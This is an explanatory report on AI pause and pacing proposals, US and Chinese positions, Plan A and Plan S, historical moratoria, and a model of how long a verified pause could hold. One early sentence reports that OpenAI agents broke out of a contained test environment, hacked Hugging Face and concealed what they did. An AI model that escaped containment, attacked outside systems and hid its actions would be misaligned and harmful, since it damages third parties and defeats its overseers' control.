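# After an AI Pause: Lasting Restraint or Rapid Restart, and What Trends in Democracy and Great-Power Relations Imply

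## What is an AI pause, and what might follow it?

An AI pause is a period, fixed or open-ended, in which developers deliberately stop making frontier AI more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Hospitals, banks and programmers would keep using existing models, but companies would stop training stronger ones. Most proposals depend on the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build nearly all of the strongest systems and each government fears that the other would use a pause to get ahead.

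The idea of an AI pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to halt their largest training runs for at least six months. None of them did, but by September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies were themselves asking for slower development. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Martin attributes the shift partly to an incident that summer. A swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a contained test environment, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concealed what they were doing. There was also a broader worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement.

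Much of a pause's value depends on how long it lasts and what happens after it ends. But people often use three other words in place of "pause", so we first need to distinguish it from them.

### Pausing, pacing, banning and delaying

Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. The term comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models, that is, to make them reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and outside evaluators would confirm the result. He proposed three steps:

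1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

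In November, Amodei (2026) went further on legislation and was blunter about pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The law he outlined would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in the form of a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a markedly stronger new model to improve later ones.

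Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry that helps explain why people who describe the danger so starkly ask only for a slower pace. If someone can invent a technology, the thinking goes, someone eventually will, so an indefinite pause looks impractical and slowing development looks like the best available option. He also says the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

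A permanent ban, unlike a pause, has no planned end. An open-ended pause is close to a permanent ban, but in practice differs in that the parties expect to resume development and prepare for it. A restart is the return to frontier development after a pause, and it can happen because the parties agree to it or because one defects. Under a permanent ban, development could resume only if the ban were repealed or breached.

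Headlines also tend to call a delay by a single company a pause. In the November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on very large amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company acted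 as a precaution, would wait longer if necessary, and would try a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer stop, and thinks that the group's model somewhat understates the effect. He rated the 14-day wait more highly, estimating that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a 60-to-90-day wait, the corresponding medians are about two months and three and a half to five months. All of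 these figures are very uncertain, but it seems right that stopping one activity delays progress only a little if related activities continue.

### Three ways a pause could end

Under lasting restraint, the limits stay in force after the governments that adopted them have left office. The parties renew the agreement at each review, inspectors keep their access, and no company trains a system more capable than the last ones built before the pause. Investment in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) settles at the level existing systems need. Research teams gradually disperse, and anyone who wants to restart has to persuade others to abandon a long-established practice.

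In a managed resumption, the parties restart AI development together on terms they set beforehand. The first visible sign would be published relaxation conditions, which are clauses that loosen or end the limits once the parties have met some test. An announcement that they had met it would follow, and then training runs would grow in steps, with inspectors still on site. Capability would rise again at a predictable pace.

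A rapid restart can begin with a breakout, in which one party secretly resumes development, or when the pause reaches its deadline and is not renewed. Either way, the other parties resume within weeks or months. The visible signs would be inspectors losing access, large training runs on chips that accumulated during the pause, and new models far more capable than the old ones. Researchers call a reserve of unused chips or ideas an overhang. Anthropic's delay is a small example, because its other research continues while the training run is on hold, and anything its researchers find in those weeks will be ready to use when the run begins.

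For the first year or two these outcomes would be hard to tell apart, because in all of them nobody would be openly training stronger AI systems. Early hints would include whether countries stockpile chips, whether laboratories keep their frontier teams together, and whether diplomats draft terms for ending the pause. These hints are ambiguous, since a government that fears a rival will break the pause has reason to stockpile chips whether or not it plans to break the pause itself.

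The outcome matters because a pause can merely delay the same race. Suppose, for illustration, that a race in which each country speeds up for fear of the other has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the two countries stop for five years, learn nothing about safety, trust each other no more than before, and start again, the chance is still 20%. People have had five more years, which is worth something, but have gone without whatever cures and growth stronger AI would have brought them. If an overhang makes the second race faster than the first, the chance may well be higher than 20%. So the pause reduces the danger only if something that affects the danger has improved by the restart. That could be more safety knowledge, more trust between the governments that resume, citizens better able to hold those governments to account, or a lower risk of war between them.

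Amodei's case for going slower rests mostly on what researchers could learn about safety. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. They have plenty to study in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and that an international agreement is probably necessary because America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. A pause that collapsed after two years could therefore have achieved most of its safety benefit if Amodei is right, but would have ended far too early if Lifland is.

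### Where Washington and Beijing stand

On 6 December 2026 Amodei moved closer to supporting a pause. He wrote on X that the American industry should not pause alone but should join a global pause that included China, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes his condition as a "truly global, verifiable pause". Six days earlier, his essay had called pausing undesirable. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because one of his main objections was that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and a verified pause that binds China removes that objection.

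He still thought such a pause very unlikely and, in remarks quoted by The News International, doubted above all that countries could sustain one for long. Reuters reported that he considers a slowdown without a common pause more realistic. In that scenario, democracies would adopt controls at home and restrict exports to China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

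President Donald Trump has rejected the calls to slow down AI. Two days after the executives' appeal in September, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI leadership as central to the contest with China, and that a divided Congress is unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. On 8 December, The News International reported that he still opposed a slowdown because restrictions would give China an advantage. His administration has taken smaller steps, however. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that encourages companies to let in outside evaluators.

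Beijing's position is less clear. Its first response was hostile, with foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warning against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later Guo sounded more open, calling for prompt safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to serve as the main channel of governance (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount".

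The latest statement came on 8 December, when a journalist asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown. According to Zhang (2026), *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (roughly, "Does China agree to slow AI development together?"), Mao did not answer yes or no. She spoke of calibrating regulation, of timely measures against loss of control, and of practical cooperation through the UN towards a framework with broad consensus. Gao advises the government but does not speak for it, so the ministry's reply is a better guide to China's position. The reply leaves room for talks without committing China to anything.

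### Plan S and Plan A

The most detailed designs for a government pause come from the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents its Plan A as a recommendation and expressly not as a prediction. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, from 2030 to 2040.

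In the Plan A scenario, the United States, China and other countries strike a deal in 2029 and let AI capability rise under agreed limits. In 2035 AI reaches what the group calls the "top-expert-dominating" level, at which it can do nearly all white-collar work. The countries then pause for five years to study their systems and refine their safety methods. In 2040 they resume development in a managed way and go on to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, described the aim in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

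Other features of the deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* are meant to keep it from collapsing. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier, and the powers accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to one another's data centres modelled on nuclear deterrence. Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum explains that each country would regulate its own companies while everyone could check what the others were doing. They report that the designers give their preferred plan, Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

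Under Plan S, which is simpler, countries stop further AI development completely, and perhaps also dismantle the supply chain for compute so that a restart would take longer. This avoids the risk of advancing AI to top-expert level, but it may make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with, say, 100,000 chips would struggle to keep up with the open projects that continue advancing under Plan A, but it might overtake everyone else under Plan S because they have stopped. Plan S also has no provision for restarting, so talks about how to resume safely could last for years while the temptation to defect grows. The group's remaining plans are less cooperative. In Plans B and C the United States and China race at nearly full speed, and in Plan B they also sabotage each other. The group regards Plan D as worse still.

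Lifland wants a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### The argument from progress since 1926

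In *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026), David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, argues for a pause far longer than five years. Unipolarity means that one state or coalition can overpower all others. Matolcsi expects this to happen within a lifetime, through an agreement like Plan A or through war. He argues that whoever holds the power will then have no geopolitical excuse for racing, and should stop scaling AI and limit the smartest systems to a narrow peacekeeping role. This is his fallback, and he would prefer that nations agree to pause earlier and let history take its ordinary course.

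He gives the reason for this preference in a few lines. Spelled out, with some steps that he leaves implicit, it runs as follows:

1. A rush to superintelligence is extremely dangerous. People would have to trust AIs to build their successors, and those successors to build others, through changes in thinking that no human could follow.
2. People, countries and the international order have become better and wiser since 1926, even if the last few years feel like a regression.
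3. The same slow improvement would continue during a pause. Nations might in time grow friendly enough that a war between great powers becomes as hard to imagine as one between France and Germany is today.
4. A pause could last long enough for that improvement to make a real difference.
5. A wiser and less divided world would make better decisions about whether, when and how to build superintelligence.
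6. The dangers of waiting are smaller than the dangers of rushing. Matolcsi takes seriously the possibility that humanity would stagnate and never resume, but he fears it less than an AI beyond anyone's understanding or correction.

These premises imply that the ordinary course of history is safer than a race to finish within the present generation's lifetime. The argument depends on the world itself improving. Unlike Amodei's case for a year or two of extra research, it does not depend on a breakthrough in alignment during the pause.

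Several of the premises are judgements about AI or about how to weigh one danger against another, and historical evidence can do little to settle them. Two others can be tested empirically. The first is that the past century shows a secular trend (one that persists for decades despite short-term ups and downs) towards freer government and less war between great powers. European integration is the most favourable example. The second is that a pause would last long enough to benefit from this trend.

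Both conditions have to hold at once, because improvement over a hundred years doesn't guarantee improvement over any particular ten or twenty. A twenty-year pause that began in 1926 would have ended in 1946, after the Depression, the spread of fascism and the Second World War. Someone comparing those two years would have concluded that waiting had made the world much worse. Matolcsi therefore thinks in generations. The pauses and delays under discussion in late 2026 range from Anthropic's six weeks to Plan A's five years, and Amodei doubts that a global pause could last long even if China joined it.

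## What followed earlier pauses and arms limits?

Amodei doubts that countries could sustain a global pause. This is partly a claim about how governments behave, so earlier pauses and arms limits offer some evidence. Of seven well-known cases, two ended in a burst of the activity they had restrained. In two others, the activity resumed under safety rules written during the pause. Two more began as temporary measures but are still in place or became permanent. The seventh, New START, capped American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, and it is still unclear whether a buildup will follow.

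### Nuclear tests and battleships

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend US nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The moratorium would start on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. All three countries hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November before stopping. They signed no agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would not test unless the West did. The moratorium rested on little more than those two statements for its last twenty months.

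The US-Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing ended on 1 September 1961, about two days after Moscow announced that it would test again. The two countries together had carried out 48 tests in 1957 and 111 in 1958. They carried out none in 1959 or 1960, then 69 in the last four months of 1961 and 175 in 1962. The causes of the moratorium's end included the crisis over Berlin, deadlock in Geneva over inspections, France's first tests in 1960, and the military's wish to try out new warheads.

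The Soviet Union was better prepared to resume testing than the United States. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume, and the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States carried out ten, all underground, and did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. President Kennedy gave a reason for the slow start in a March 1962 speech, saying that top scientists in a free society will not keep preparing for an experiment that may never take place.

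But the restart did not end restraint. In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the three countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections each side would accept. The United States and the Soviet Union kept developing weapons through underground tests, conducting 54 in 1964, but neither country has tested above ground since 1962. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. President Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of it in 2023 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026).

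The naval limits had a much firmer legal basis. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships, scrapped many existing ones and agreed not to start new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause in battleship building through 1936 for the three largest navies and limited their smaller warships.

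The treaty almost stopped the building of new battleships and battlecruisers until its limits lapsed. From 1917 to 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan laid down about 25 of these ships, many of which they never finished because of the treaty. From its signature to the end of 1936 they laid down two, both British ships that the treaty expressly allowed. From 1937 to 1941 they laid down 22, starting with two that Britain began on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed.

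At least part of that burst had causes other than pent-up demand. The United States ordered most of its new battleships after Japan invaded China in 1937, and it would surely have built many warships in those years even if no treaty had limited it before. The political cause of the breakdown came earlier. Japan wanted a fleet equal to the American and British ones, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty.

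Meanwhile, naval competition had shifted to cruisers and aircraft carriers. The Washington treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built more cruisers at the maximum size. The American and Japanese navies also converted four half-built battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty permitted. Two of these, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

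### Gene splicing and dangerous viruses

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes or new resistance to antibiotics might escape from a laboratory. The request had no legal force and no fixed end, but the group also called for an international conference to work out how to proceed.

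About 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated danger, using sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into formal guidelines in June 1976. The institutes loosened the rules several times over the next five years as the feared accidents did not occur. Genentech, founded in the spring of 1976, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and sold shares to the public in 1980.

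The American pause on gain-of-function research went less smoothly. This research alters viruses in ways that may make them more infectious or deadly, to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It set no end date and said the pause would last until the government had a new policy. The pause affected about twenty existing projects, and officials soon exempted several of them.

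The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, and set up a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through it over the next five years. Critics thought the review too narrow and secretive, and the argument became much more bitter after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so the managed resumption did not settle the matter permanently.

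In January 2012 influenza researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause on similar experiments, which also overran and lasted about a year. In both fields, though, the people who stopped expected to start again, and someone was responsible for writing the terms for resuming.

### Reactors and whales

Germany's nuclear moratorium, by contrast, led to a permanent shutdown. On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent law that let German reactors run for longer. The next day she announced that the country's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months of safety checks. Those seven, and an eighth that was already out of service, never restarted. By the end of June parliament had voted to close all seventeen German reactors by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 only because Russia's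 invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy shortage.

The three-month pause was only one reason Germany gave up nuclear power, and it restored an older policy that already had wide support. An earlier government had decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima. A strong anti-nuclear movement was ready to use the opportunity, and two weeks into the moratorium the Greens won the state election in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold.

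In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, voted to cut commercial whaling quotas to zero from 1986 and promised to review the decision by 1990. By 1994 it had completed the main scientific task, adopting a formula for how many whales hunters could safely take, but the quotas stayed at zero. Raising them takes a three-quarters majority, and by then many members opposed commercial whaling on principle.

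The ban has not stopped all whaling. Norway, which had lodged a formal objection, resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Iceland followed in 2006. Japan hunted under a scientific exemption until 2019, when it left the commission and began commercial whaling in its own waters. But Norway and Japan together now usually take fewer than a thousand whales a year, whereas whalers killed more than 60,000 a year in the early 1960s.

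### New START since February 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Strategic weapons are those with enough range to reach the other country. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments extended it by five years, the only extension it permitted. When it expired in 2026, they had no treaty limit on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

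Even before then, the checks had broken down. Russia last supplied data in September 2022, when it had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Putin suspended Russia's participation the following year. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the US State Department judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024 but had not violated it on a large scale.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States refused, mostly because of China, and called the treaty a "bad deal". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty binding only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do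 nothing drastic for six months. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

So far neither side seems to have rushed to add warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 1,796 deployed warheads in March 2026 and, in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, that the United States had about 1,770 in February. Both estimates are above the old treaty limit, but they include all the weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. By the treaty's counting rules, Russia still appears to be below the limit.

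However, these estimates date from the first weeks after expiry and will grow less reliable without data exchanges. Both countries also have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. The same researchers estimate that Russia could in theory increase its deployed force by up to 60%. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, fully loading the submarines' missiles could take months, and changing the warheads on all the land-based missiles could take several years.

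Political trends point towards larger arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the US and Russian stockpiles were relatively stable in 2025, but it expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the years ahead. In June a US Senate committee proposed two new short-range nuclear weapons that the Pentagon had not asked for (Liang, *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, 2026). New START never covered short-range weapons, so the proposal is more a sign of the mood in Congress than a result of the treaty's expiry.

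Diplomacy has made a little progress. In October Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Moscow saw no basis for resuming talks with Washington on strategic stability. A month later Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did leave out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. Putin has said he will decide in 2027 whether Russia should keep observing the old limits.

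### The seven cases compared

| Case | Intended length | Actual length | Next five years | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | One year, renewable | 34 months, 1958–61 | 175 US and Soviet tests in 1962; ban on all but underground tests from 1963 | Berlin crisis, failed talks, new warheads to test |
| Naval limits | Ten-year building holiday, later extended to end of 1936 | Nearly 15 years, 1922–36 | 22 battleships begun, against two under the limits | Japan's demand for equality, approach of war |
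| Recombinant DNA | Until a conference agreed how to proceed | 7 months for most work; 23 months until US guidelines | Rules loosened repeatedly; biotechnology industry took off | Agreed safety measures |
| Gain-of-function funding | Until a new US policy | 38 months, 2014–17 | A handful of projects went through special review | New review process |
| German reactors | Three months | Permanent; last closures in 2023 | None of the eight idle reactors restarted | Public opposition, other sources of power |
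| Commercial whaling | Review due by 1990 | 40 years so far | Quotas stayed at zero; Norway resumed in 1993 | Little demand, high bar for lifting the ban |
| New START | Ten years, plus one five-year extension | 15 years, 2011–26 | Unfinished; no visible surge in the first ten months | US wish to include China, war in Ukraine |

### What explains the difference?

Military value correctly predicts whether a limit ended in a rush in six of the seven cases. Both of the limits that ended in a rush applied to weapons, and none of the four civilian pauses ended that way. New START is the exception, because nothing has more military value than a nuclear warhead, yet ten months have passed without a visible sprint. This is probably because each side already has enough warheads to destroy the other, so a few hundred more would change little. (Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit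 that "you only need about ten".) In 1961 and 1937, by contrast, governments believed that a new warhead design or a new class of battleship could shift the balance. The likelihood of a rush therefore seems to depend on how much a country would gain from a short lead, which can be small even for a very destructive weapon.

Ease of detection only partly explains whether limits lasted. Battleships and atmospheric nuclear tests are very hard to hide, but the limits on both still ended in a rush. Detection could not prevent this, because the countries that left did so openly. In 1961 the United States could easily detect Soviet tests but did not know that the Soviet Union was preparing for them. Scientists largely respected the 1974 pause in biology research, even though nobody could have policed the world's laboratories. Detection did help shape the 1963 treaty, which covered the tests that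 each side could monitor from a distance. Where cheating is hard to detect, an agreement can appear to be working long after one party has abandoned it. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them.

The outcomes don't correlate with the number of parties either. A moratorium among three countries collapsed within three years, while a whaling ban among dozens has lasted for forty. It matters more whether a single outsider can undermine the arrangement. Norway's whaling doesn't threaten other countries' security, so they can object to it and still keep their own ban. Japan's departure in 1936 was enough to end the naval limits, because its rivals couldn't ignore its fleet. China is now having a similar effect on nuclear arms control, though it hasn't broken any promise. SIPRI estimates China's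 arsenal at around 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other country's.

Of the possible explanations for why some limits lasted, the availability of substitutes fits these cases best. Germany could burn coal and gas, import electricity and build wind farms instead of using nuclear power. By the 1980s vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced most whale products. In 1963 the nuclear powers could give up atmospheric testing because they could test underground. Molecular biologists had no substitute for recombinant DNA, so they wanted to resume using it and quickly worked out the terms. But a substitute can also shift competition elsewhere, as happened with carriers and cruisers under the naval treaties, so a limit may last for decades without making anyone much safer.

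Whether an industry survives affects how fast a restart can be. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia had closed their whaling industries before the whaling ban and never returned, while Norway, Iceland and Japan still had whalers and all went back to commercial hunting. Kennedy's remark about scientists made the same point about weapons laboratories. But an industry's survival does not decide the outcome. Germany's reactor industry was intact when the country voted to give up nuclear power, and it shrank because of that decision. The American and Russian stores of spare warheads make a quick build-up possible, but so far they seem to have stayed in storage.

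### Why these cases give no odds

Two of these seven cases ended in a rush, but they are not a random sample of past pauses, so they don't show that an AI pause has a roughly 30% chance of ending the same way. People remember these cases because they ended dramatically or because they suit an argument about AI. A set that included human cloning, the biological weapons convention and a few forgotten fishing closures would give a different fraction. The fraction also depends on when the account of each case ends. Nuclear testing counts as a failure if the account ends in 1962 and as a partial success if it continues to 1963.

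There is little systematic evidence on how long arms-control agreements last, but one analysis covers how much notice countries must give before leaving international agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests a four-month notice period for an AI agreement. It cites Koremenos and Nau's analysis of 86 international agreements, in which four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. This does not show how often countries leave, or when. A notice period also helps only if countries respect it, as Japan did with its two-year requirement. The test moratorium had no binding notice period, and the Soviet Union gave about two days' notice.

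### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI has most in common with the nuclear tests and the battleships. The United States and China are rivals, and many people in both countries believe that even a short lead could be worth a great deal. Preparations for a restart would be easier to hide than the restart itself, as they were before nuclear testing resumed in 1961. If a government limited only the largest training runs, its companies might make progress in other ways, as navies turned to aircraft carriers when battleships were limited. Finke notes that a cap on the computing power used for training would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their algorithms and data.

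As in the two biology pauses, the danger from frontier AI comes partly from the research itself, a fairly small group of laboratories leads the field, and insiders have asked for restraint. Everyone involved also has something valuable to gain from resuming. But the biologists at Asilomar could agree within days on safety measures that most of them trusted, such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent for a system smarter than they are. If they did not find one, a restart could look more like the gain-of-function case, with slipping deadlines and a review process that few people trusted.

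AI is less similar to reactors and whaling. Public fear could make a temporary stop more lasting, especially after a serious accident, and existing AI models would meet some of the demand for better ones. But a government that suspected a rival of building something stronger would consider them a poor substitute. And because existing models would stay in use during a pause, the industry would survive it, with paying customers, working data centres and many of the same engineers. The version of Plan S that dismantles the chip supply chain would bring AI closer to those cases by removing much of what a restart needs.

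New START may be the most useful comparison, since it also has two leading powers, a growing third party outside the agreement (for AI, this could be any country that refused to join) and a reserve that either side could use at short notice. Data centres serving customers during a pause would be a little like warheads in storage, because a country could switch some of them to training a new model much faster than it could build new data centres. But Russia and the United States may have waited to deploy more warheads because a few hundred more would gain them very little, whereas a few months of secret AI progress could gain a country far more.

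## How long could the United States and China keep a pause?

A pause between the United States and China would last only while each country could catch the other cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated how long that might be for two rivals, one ahead of the other. In the main example, both would find a pause worth keeping for about 19 months, whereas Plan A calls for five years. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the factors that lengthen or shorten this period are more useful than the estimate itself.

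### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan's model covers the period between two milestones. At the first, AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At the second, it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leading country takes 18 months to get from one to the other. Its progress follows a simple rule:

growth in capability = research productivity × √(research compute)

Productivity rises as models improve because AI helps with AI research. In the example, it rises tenfold between the two milestones. The square root represents an assumption that compute has diminishing returns, so four times as much compute only doubles the pace.

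The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap between the two countries, so it is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower gets close. This is why a follower that is six months behind needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the formula would be:

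catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the example, the 12-month catch-up time is an input, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project along with the six-month lag. The model then implies that diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

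During a pause that both countries respect, the gap between them stays the same. But companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years each country would have 16 times as much, so a secret project could do research about four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 5.74 months, even though neither country had released a better model.

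That catch-up time sets the response window, which is how long the leader has to discover a breakout and act on it. If the leader needs a month or two to restart its own programme, the window is shorter by that much. Gan's main example assumes the leader can restart at once.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Gan gives each country a score for every outcome. Each scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly and gets away with it scores 3.2, while a rival that keeps pausing scores 0.6. To calculate these scores, Gan assumes values for survival and strategic control, development costs, and a chance of catastrophe of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

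If a country cheats and its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts and both end up racing. A cheater therefore scores 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected score is then no better than 2.5. As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%.

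Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5 in this example (2.5 minus 1.0). At the assumed cost, that budget pays for inspectors who would take 18 months on average to uncover a breakout. They would have a 32% chance of finding one within 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Once the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

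| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find a breakout (months) | Each country's score after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time exceeds the critical window after month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but after paying them, each country would score 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

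A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating here, but a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three. If the governments insisted on a 50% chance of detecting a breakout, monitoring would cost slightly more than either would pay, even on the first day of the pause.

In the model, the countries could cooperate before month 18.9, but they might not, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. A government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, even if both would prefer a pause that held.

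### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
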